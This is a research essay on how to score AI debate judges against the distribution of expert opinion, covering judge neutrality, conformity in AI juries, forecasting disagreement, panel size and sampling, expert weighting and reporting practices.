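The researchers could ask a third question: what share of the experts would choose "adopt" if they knew what came up in the debate? To score the answer, they would need the experts to vote again. Having the experts read the whole transcript is risky, because a skilled debater could mislead them in the same way as the judge, and the judge would then score well for being fooled. Showing them only the claim about the double counting and the evidence for it is safer. The experts can say first whether the claim is true and then whether it changes their answer. If two experts who opposed adoption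 switch, the key becomes 80% "adopt".

The panel's earlier split is still a useful warning, because an argument that seems decisive to a judge may be one the experts rejected years ago. When a verdict is far from the panel's opinion, researchers can ask an expert to examine the argument that persuaded the judge, instead of automatically counting the difference as an error or as progress.

### AI judges on questions without a consensus

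*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how AI judges behave when people disagree. Its No-Consensus Benchmark contains about 900 questions, drawn from ten datasets, that each have two defensible answers. They cover moral dilemmas, causation, ambiguous language, unsolved problems, matters of taste, political controversies and social norms. One question is whether it is better to have a large social circle than a few close friends, and another is whether there are parallel universes.

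For the four datasets with records of how people had answered, they used questions on which no answer had received more than 70% of responses. For the others, they mostly chose questions by type or by the source's label. They acknowledge that people may disagree about whether some questions should be included, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

In each debate, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds. A third copy then chose a winner or declared a tie, and the researchers repeated the judging with the order of the sides reversed. They compared the share of ties with how often the same model gave a neutral reply, such as "debatable", when they asked it the question directly. They also had each model compare one short answer from each side, without a debate. The figures below are averages of their results across the ten datasets.

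| Model | Neutral when answering directly | Ties when comparing two short answers | Ties when judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | Under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | Under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 38% |

All five models were generally less neutral as debate judges than when they answered directly. The drop was especially large for political controversies, where Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 90% neutral answers to 11% ties. There were a few exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous-language questions, where it was neutral 10% of the time when answering directly but declared a tie in 59% of debates.

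Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality. Models were less neutral after a debate than when they answered directly, but every model declared more ties after a debate than after reading two short answers. Most of the drop in neutrality therefore seems to come from asking a model to compare two sides rather than from the debate. The judging instructions also differed between debates and short answers, so it isn't clear that debate itself made ties more common.

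A tie also doesn't mean the same thing as a "debatable" answer. A judge may pick a winner only because one side argued better, and still consider the question open. On matters of taste, GPT-4o declared a tie 99% of the time when it compared the bare answers "yes" and "no", because neither gave it anything to assess, and 22% of the time when it compared full answers. Presumably it would have rated the questions as equally debatable in both cases.

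Even the direct answers depended on how the instructions were worded. On questions where websites give conflicting evidence, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 85% of the time when the instructions offered a neutral option and 31% of the time when they didn't.

The researchers also tried every combination of judge and debaters. Whichever model was debating, GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11%. They take this as a sign that judges stick to their original stance however persuasive the debaters are. But a steady tie rate doesn't show that the judge tied on the same questions, or that the same side won the rest. The rate was also less steady within some datasets. On 43 moral dilemmas, GPT-4o's tie rate ranged from 14% to 49% depending on the debaters.

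The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues give better evidence of a fixed stance. The judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time no matter who defended it. If judges behave like this, a comparison of debate procedures may mostly measure how well the judge's existing opinions match the panel's.

Radharapu and colleagues also measured how far the models' verdicts were from the human split on questions with recorded human answers about moral dilemmas, causation and ambiguous language. They ran each judge three times and averaged the results, counting a win for A as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two wins and a tie, for example, give A a share of 0.83. Judges that compared both sides directly were further from the human split, and tied less often, than judges that scored each side separately.

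This measurement covered only judges outside debate. It also favours judges who declare ties, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which people were fairly evenly split. A judge who always declares a tie gives A a share of 0.5, which is close to the human split on all of them.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave quite differently. The problems with interpreting ties would still apply.

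### Reading a jury's votes as a distribution

Using several judges instead of one produces a split vote that looks like a panel's distribution of opinion. In their 2026 NeurIPS paper, Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of AI models on questions with known answers. They scored the juries for accuracy and didn't compare the vote shares with a distribution of expert opinion, but their results are relevant to whether researchers should make that comparison.

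Among human judges, a vote weighted by confidence was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote both before and after the debate, so the debate improved both equally. Human jurors did not become more accurate after discussing the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their individual accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

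In each AI jury, the researchers told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one, so that the two camps always differed in size by one judge. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote, but neither gain was statistically significant. Making the judges discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the researchers filled seven-judge juries from a pool of five different models.

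Discussion can hurt partly because outnumbered judges give in. In the three-judge juries, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during an open discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. In the open discussions, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of incorrect ones adopted the right answer. With seven judges, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Yet the correct judges were more confident on average. In juries of different models, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave in and 27.8% of incorrect ones switched to the right answer.

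Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among judges who are all alike. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between correct and incorrect judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.22) when they allowed for how confident the minority and majority judges were. Another explanation they mention is that models may hold on to an assigned false belief more firmly than to an assigned true one. The evidence that outnumbered judges conform is much stronger.

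Conformity is a problem for anyone who wants to read the votes as a distribution. If the judges in a three-member jury switched independently at the rates above, about one in five juries that began split two to one would become unanimous during open discussion. The majority's share in those juries would rise from 67% to 100%, although nobody had learned anything new about how experts divide. Researchers who want vote shares should therefore collect the votes before the judges talk.

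Votes collected before any discussion still depend on who is on the jury. After the debate, judges in the three-member juries were right 97.1% of the time if their instructions contained the true belief and 3.9% of the time if they contained the false one. A jury with two judges given one belief and one given the other would nearly always vote two to one, because of the instructions the researchers had written. Human juries have the same problem in a milder form. A jury's split can stand in for the expert panel's only if the jurors have similar priorities and knowledge to the experts, which is unlikely when members of the public judge a debate about monetary policy.

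Weighting the votes by confidence makes the shares even harder to interpret. If two judges choose A with a confidence of 55 and one chooses B with a confidence of 95, A gets 67% of the votes but only 54% of the weight. The weighted share mixes how many judges chose A with how sure they were, while a panel distribution counts each expert once. Weighting makes more sense when the aim is accuracy, since confidence was at least somewhat informative. Across the debate and discussion groups, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and those who reported a confidence of 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time.

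### Whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement

If a jury's votes are a poor guide to the panel's split, researchers can ask a model to forecast the split directly. Ni and colleagues found that reasoning at length before answering can make these forecasts worse, although models that reason this way do very well in mathematics and programming.

Researchers compared models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. The models predicted what share of people would label a post as hateful or emotional, or would prefer one chatbot reply to another. On items where at least a third of people disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Making the reasoning models think for longer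 rarely helped.

In 70% of comparisons, the ordinary models did better on contested items when they worked step by step than when they answered immediately, so reasoning wasn't harmful in itself. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer makes it harder for a model to account for several defensible answers. They read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model predicted differently. In 85% of them, the reasoning model based its prediction on everyone applying the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account.

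How the researchers asked the model mattered even more. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose a label. In another, they asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted its answers as votes. The estimated share was closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons on contested items, but counting votes was usually better at identifying the majority label. The better method therefore depends on whether the answer key is the full split or the majority label, as with X and Y.

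None of the methods did well on the contested items. Always guessing 50% would have been off by at most 17 percentage points, because the minority share was always at least a third. The language models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points, although the models weren't told that all these items were contested. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best language model on the contested items in four of the five datasets, but a researcher with only ten experts and a few dozen questions couldn't train such a model.

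Sampling a model repeatedly helps if the researcher averages its predictions instead of counting votes. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict the distribution of human labels ten times for each item in the LeWiDi-2025 competition. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the error by a little under a tenth on all four datasets.

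Averaging the forecasts was likely to help somewhat, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the panel's share is 0.6 and two forecasts are 0.9 and 0.5, their errors are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The mean forecast is 0.7, with an error of 0.1. If both forecasts are too high, averaging them is no better, on average, than picking one at random, so it can't correct a model that consistently underestimates disagreement.

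Ruiz and colleagues also tried to pick the best of the ten predictions. They had another model grade each step of the reasoning behind them and kept the prediction with the highest marks. This method works well in mathematics, but here it was hardly better than using a single prediction. Good predictions were available, since always choosing the one closest to the human answers would have cut the error on the sarcasm dataset from 1.00 to 0.51. The grader couldn't identify that prediction, perhaps because sound reasoning about what a sentence means can still lead to a bad guess about how other people read it.

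Both studies used crowd annotators and short texts, and neither involved a debate. For now, the sensible way to get a forecast from an AI judge is to ask it directly for the share several times and average the replies. It would also be worth comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model on a few questions where the panel's split is already known.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

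A limited search found no debate experiment that scores verdicts against a distribution of expert opinion. The closest experiments use expert or human judgement in other ways.

*TRAE* (2026) uses AI models to label text about companies' environmental, social and governance record. When the models are unsure of a label, they debate it and an AI judge decides. The resulting labels matched expert annotations more often than labels chosen by majority vote. This score measures agreement with the experts' labels, so it doesn't show whether the judge could predict which cases the experts would disagree on.

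In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two AI models debate whether a document is relevant to a search query. If they still disagree after the last round, a person decides. The paper treats their disagreement as a sign that the case is hard, but does not check whether human assessors would also have disagreed.

Radharapu and colleagues could run a first test with little new data. They already have debate verdicts on roughly 300 questions for which they also know how people answered, and they could compare the two as they did for judges outside debate. Because the human answers come from crowd workers and internet users, this would not show how well debate verdicts match expert opinion. To test that, researchers would have to recruit an expert panel, ask the judge to forecast its answers before and after each debate, and check whether the second forecast is closer to the panel's actual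 answers.

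## How large and how varied a panel must be

Anyone running that experiment would first have to decide how many experts to recruit and where to find them. Suppose 60% of all the people qualified to answer a question favour A, and researchers pick ten of them at random. The panel's share for A has a standard error, the typical size of its gap from the true share, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

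or about 15 percentage points. Splits of seven to three and five to five are both ordinary results.

| Panel size | Standard error of the share | Chance that most of the panel picks B | Chance of a tie | Average distance of a 60 to 40 verdict from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 17% | 20% | 0.12 |
| 30 | 9 points | 10% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 5 points | 2% | 1% | 0.04 |

Under the majority key, a judge who always sided with most of the field would be marked wrong on about one in five of the questions where the panel didn't tie. Asking more questions of this kind would leave the judge's expected score at 79%. An eleventh expert would prevent ties, but the majority would then choose B 25% of the time.

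The majority key is reliable on lopsided questions, even with a small panel. If 90% of the field favours A, a panel of ten almost never gives B the majority, but the share of the panel favouring A still has a standard error of 9 points. A small panel therefore makes the majority key very unreliable on close questions and the distribution key imprecise on nearly all questions.

These figures assume a large field. If only 40 people are qualified, a panel of ten includes a quarter of them, and the standard error for a 60 to 40 split drops to about 14 points.

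### Why a perfect verdict seems to miss

A judge who correctly puts 60% on A will rarely match a panel of ten exactly. Let $p$ be the share of the whole field that favours A, $s$ the panel's share, $n$ the panel's size and $q$ the judge's verdict. The average squared distance between panel and verdict is

$$E\left[(s-q)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is the judge's own error, and the second comes from chance in which experts are picked for the panel. With $p = 0.6$ and ten experts, the second term is 0.024, so a perfect verdict scores about as badly as one that is 15 points off and scored against the whole field.

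Researchers don't know $p$, but they can estimate the second term from the panel and subtract it:

$$(s-q)^2 - \frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}$$

The divisor is $n-1$ because small samples look slightly more unanimous, on average, than the field they come from. If the panel splits seven to three and the verdict is 0.6, the squared distance is 0.01 and the correction is 0.023, which leaves −0.013. If the panel splits four to six, the result is 0.04 − 0.027, or 0.013. Negative scores look odd, but researchers should keep them, since a perfect verdict averages zero only if they stay in. (The formula covers the share for one answer. A researcher who adds the squares for both answers, as in the earlier table of distances, should subtract twice as much.)

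The correction is the same for every judge scored against a given panel, so it never changes which of two procedures ranks higher. It matters when estimating how close a procedure comes to expert opinion and when comparing studies with panels of different sizes.

Cross-entropy needs no correction, because its average over random panels equals its value for the whole field. KL divergence does need one, because it subtracts the lowest possible cross-entropy, which depends on the panel. Total variation distance has no equally simple correction, but researchers can estimate the effect of chance by simulating thousands of panels of ten from a field that splits exactly as the judge predicted and measuring their average distance from the prediction. If the judge predicted a 60 to 40 split, that average is 0.12, so a distance of 0.12 from a real panel is no evidence against the judge.

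### Comparing the judge with a held-out expert

Another way to interpret a judge's score is to compare it with how well a panel member would have done. The researcher removes one expert, then scores that expert's answer and the judge's against the other nine. After repeating this for each expert, the researcher compares the experts' average score with the judge's.

When each expert gives a single pick, the comparison overstates the judge's performance. On a panel that splits six to four for "adopt", each of the six agrees with five of their nine colleagues, and each of the four agrees with three, so the average agreement is 47%. A judge who says "adopt" agrees with 60% of the panel and appears to beat the typical expert by 13 points, only because the judge picked the majority side and four of the experts didn't.

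Giving the judge and the held-out expert the same task is fairer. Before the debate, each expert predicts what share of the others will choose "adopt", much as in Prelec and colleagues' method. The researcher then scores the held-out expert's prediction and the judge's against the same nine answers, so both are subject to the same sampling noise. A judge who does as well as the experts knows the field's divisions about as well as its members do. That may be an easy standard to meet if experts tend to overestimate support for their own side.

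### More questions or more experts per question

Experts' time is limited, so researchers have to choose between asking a few people many questions and asking many people a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, then simulated answers from people and from two AI models. One AI model answered just as people did, and the other's answers contained a set amount of noise. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test could detect that the first AI model was better.

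The table gives results for three of the datasets, with 30% noise.

| What people judged | Scoring against the majority: total ratings | Best number of raters per item | Scoring against the distribution: total ratings | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, across 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

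Pandita and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 ratings are enough if researchers choose the right measure, usually with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items to score against the majority vote and adding raters to score against the range of opinion. They consider the usual three to five raters per item too few. Similarly, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for numerical ratings, even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and as many as 100 could be worthwhile on a fixed budget.

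With 80 raters per item, the 500 ratings in the table cover only about six conversations. Six policy questions couldn't represent a subject, however well researchers knew the field's opinion on each. The best number of raters per item also depends on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, five to seven raters were best for the distribution measure on these three datasets.

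Their simulation probably exaggerates the value of extra raters for a debate experiment. Each simulated model gave as many answers per item as the people did, so adding raters also made the models' own distributions steadier. A judge who states a probability, such as 60%, has no such sampling noise to reduce. If researchers compare two such judges by squared distance and draw new experts for every question, the noise from sampling experts depends only on the total number of ratings, while the noise from the choice of questions falls only when they add questions. Under those assumptions, asking ten experts about each of 100 questions is better than asking 100 experts about each of ten.

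*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also recommends spending the budget on more items. Its evidence is narrow because it compares one rating per document with two, but does not compare ten with 100.

The calculation changes if the same experts answer every question, as they would on most panels. A panel that happens to contain too many supporters of government action will lean the same way on every policy question, and more questions won't cancel the lean. Suppose ten experts answer 40 questions in which A is always the more interventionist answer, and the panel's errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.2. The panel's average share for A will typically be about 7 points off, compared with about 2 points if each question had a new panel.

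Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings, including 123 people's ratings of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 20% noise, scoring against the distribution took 1,000 ratings if they ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 if they kept each person's ratings together. Scoring against the majority took 25,000 ratings if they ignored who had rated what, and even 50,000 weren't enough if they kept each person's ratings together.

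The right panel size depends on the claim. To estimate how experts divide on one question with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a researcher needs about 100 of them. For comparing two debate procedures, having 20 experts answer 50 questions each seems a better use of 1,000 ratings. Drawing a random 20 experts from a larger pool for each question would be better still, because no single group's lean would affect the whole study.

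### Which experts to ask

Random sampling requires a definition of the field. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), shows how much that definition can matter. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions on 100 topics, and 1,785 completed the survey.

When asked whether it is permissible to eat animals, 44.9% of respondents accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of how people should act. This gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the sampling error of a ten-person panel, so a researcher could recruit from either group. But the gap may depend on the question's wording. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier study in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively on a scale.

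The majority answer on whether God exists depends on which philosophers are asked. In the whole survey, 18.9% accepted or leaned towards theism. The online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* gives the figure for philosophers of religion as 69.5%. A typical panel of ten would include two theists if the researcher recruited from the whole profession and seven if they recruited only philosophers of religion.

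The specialists have presumably read more of the arguments, which is a reason to prefer them. But people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the philosophy of religion, so the higher figure may partly reflect who enters the field. The shares alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. It would help to know what specialists believed before they specialized and whether they later changed their minds. When a researcher can't tell, the safest course is to recruit both specialists and non-specialists and report their views separately.

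People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Only 23% of the philosophers completed the survey. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and women were under-represented by about a quarter. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Few results moved by more than 3 points, although the share who thought contradictions can't be true fell by almost 10 points.

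Even willingness to answer extra questions was related to opinion. Every respondent had to answer 50 questions and could volunteer for more. Among those whose compulsory set included the question about immortality, 36.7% would choose to live forever. Including the volunteers raised this to 43.3%.

Reweighting works poorly on a panel of ten, where a group may have one member or none. Fixing the number of panelists from each group in advance works better. Suppose half the qualified people are economists, 90% of whom favour a policy, and half are ethicists, 30% of whom do, so overall support is 60%. An estimate of that support from a panel of five economists and five ethicists has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 15 for ten people drawn without regard to profession.

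Researchers should also expect some answers to be unusable. Newcomb's problem asks whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has guessed the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. In the survey, 31.2% chose one box, 39.0% chose two and 30.2% gave some other response. If a debate allows only the two standard answers, a panel of ten philosophers may supply about seven usable votes.

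### Experts from the same school

If a researcher asks one economist to recommend nine others, the ten may share teachers and assumptions. For measuring opinion in the field, they are then worth fewer than ten separate recruits. If the correlation between any two members' answers is $\rho$, the equivalent number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 3.6. A panel of 100 recruited in the same way is worth only 4.8.

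A random sample avoids that problem even if one school dominates the field, because the school's dominance is part of what the researcher wants to measure. But random sampling doesn't make the experts independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires, since a whole school can share a mistake.

Philosophers in the same school don't always agree as much as its name suggests. Bourget and Chalmers found small clusters of related views in their survey, but no large ones. Whether a philosopher believes in God accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in answers to the other questions. A researcher who sorted philosophers by school could therefore misjudge how independent they are on a given question.

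An alternative is to group experts by how they answer. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do this for crowd annotators in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They calculate how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, allowing for chance, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group annotators who tend to agree. This split eleven people who had labelled the sentiment of Nigerian Pidgin tweets into groups of three, three and five. Each group's label for a text is the one most of its members chose.

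This method applied to 15 of their 40 datasets. In the others, the same few people had labelled everything, so each person counted as a group. On 11 of the 15, models trained on the groups' labels and combined by vote beat a model trained on the overall majority label. Some gains are less impressive than they look. On the Pidgin tweets, the score rose from 23.5 to 51.4 out of 100, but labelling every tweet negative would have scored about 24, so the comparison model may have failed to learn. Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label, so the scores can't show whether grouping preserves minority views.

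For an expert panel, clustering is more useful for describing the key than for building it. Suppose six experts from one school choose "adopt", while two experts from each of two other schools choose "reject". "Adopt" wins six to four if people are counted, but "reject" wins two to one if schools are counted. Agreement data can show that the six vote together, but the researcher must still decide whether to count people or schools.

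The groups are also unreliable when experts have answered only a few questions. If two experts agree on half of all possible questions, their agreement rate on a sample of ten has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The algorithm produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if no real groups exist. Researchers can guard against this by splitting the questions in half and checking that the same groups appear in both halves.

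### Equal weights or Cooke's weights

Instead of giving each expert one vote, researchers can use Roger Cooke's classical model, from his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, it weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The researcher knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

Each test question asks for a quantity, such as how many jobs a past policy eliminated. The expert gives three figures, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Over 20 such questions, the truth should fall below the lowest figure about once, between the lowest and middle figures about nine times, between the middle and highest about nine times, and above the highest about once.

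Cooke's calibration score is the probability that outcomes would differ from an expert's stated chances at least as much as they did if those chances were right. An expert whose stated chances match the outcomes exactly scores 1. If the truth falls below an overconfident expert's range on four of 20 questions, above it on four, and evenly on either side of the middle estimate on the other 12, the expert scores about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

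Because the scores differ so sharply, one or two people can get most of the weight. If three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rest have none, their weighted share has about as much sampling error as that of two equally weighted experts. Concentrating the weight this way may be acceptable when the aim is an accurate forecast, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to describe how a field divides.

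Researchers also disagree about how much the weights improve forecasts on questions that were not used to set them. They can check this by setting the weights on half of the test questions and comparing them with equal weights on the other half.

Experts can't be weighted by performance on questions of value, because no test question about how much fairness matters has a known answer. An expert who predicted job losses well has earned more influence over the forecast of job losses, but no more say over whether those losses are worth accepting. For the policy question, it makes sense to use Cooke's weights for the forecasts, if suitable test questions exist, and equal weights for the rest.

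### What a study should publish

The most useful thing to publish is each expert's answer to each question, because nobody can calculate the other keys from the majority answers alone. Each expert should have a code that stays the same throughout. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit such codes, and without them nobody can tell whether the same few people were in the minority each time.

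The data should record whether an expert rejected every answer or skipped the question. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes what happens when the two are confused. Three people labelled the emotions in 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184. When the researchers counted that person's blanks as "no emotion", agreement with one colleague was 0.08 out of 1. On the 184 sentences alone, it was 0.39. Some of the rise may be because those sentences were easier, since the other two annotators also agreed more on them. Readers could not have detected the problem from published vote shares alone.

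Researchers should publish each expert's reasons with the answers. If they asked the same expert twice or held a discussion, they should publish the answers from every stage. On a small panel, a speciality and a few sentences of reasoning may identify someone, so before experts answer, they need to know what will be published.

Researchers should report their selection rule, including who counted as qualified, how they found these people, how many they invited and how many answered. If they set quotas for professions or dropped anyone, they should give the numbers and the reasons. They should also report the exact wording of the questions and the date of the survey, since opinion may change before someone repeats the study.

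Researchers should report scores under at least two keys, such as the majority and the distribution, plus the response set if the experts supplied one. They should name the main key before they see any verdicts. They can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, as Pandita and colleagues do. To resample, they draw experts and questions at random from their own data, allowing repeats, until they have as many of each as before, and recalculate the gap between the two procedures. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a rough range. If procedure X leads under the majority key in nearly every repetition but under the distribution key in only half of them, researchers should report both results.
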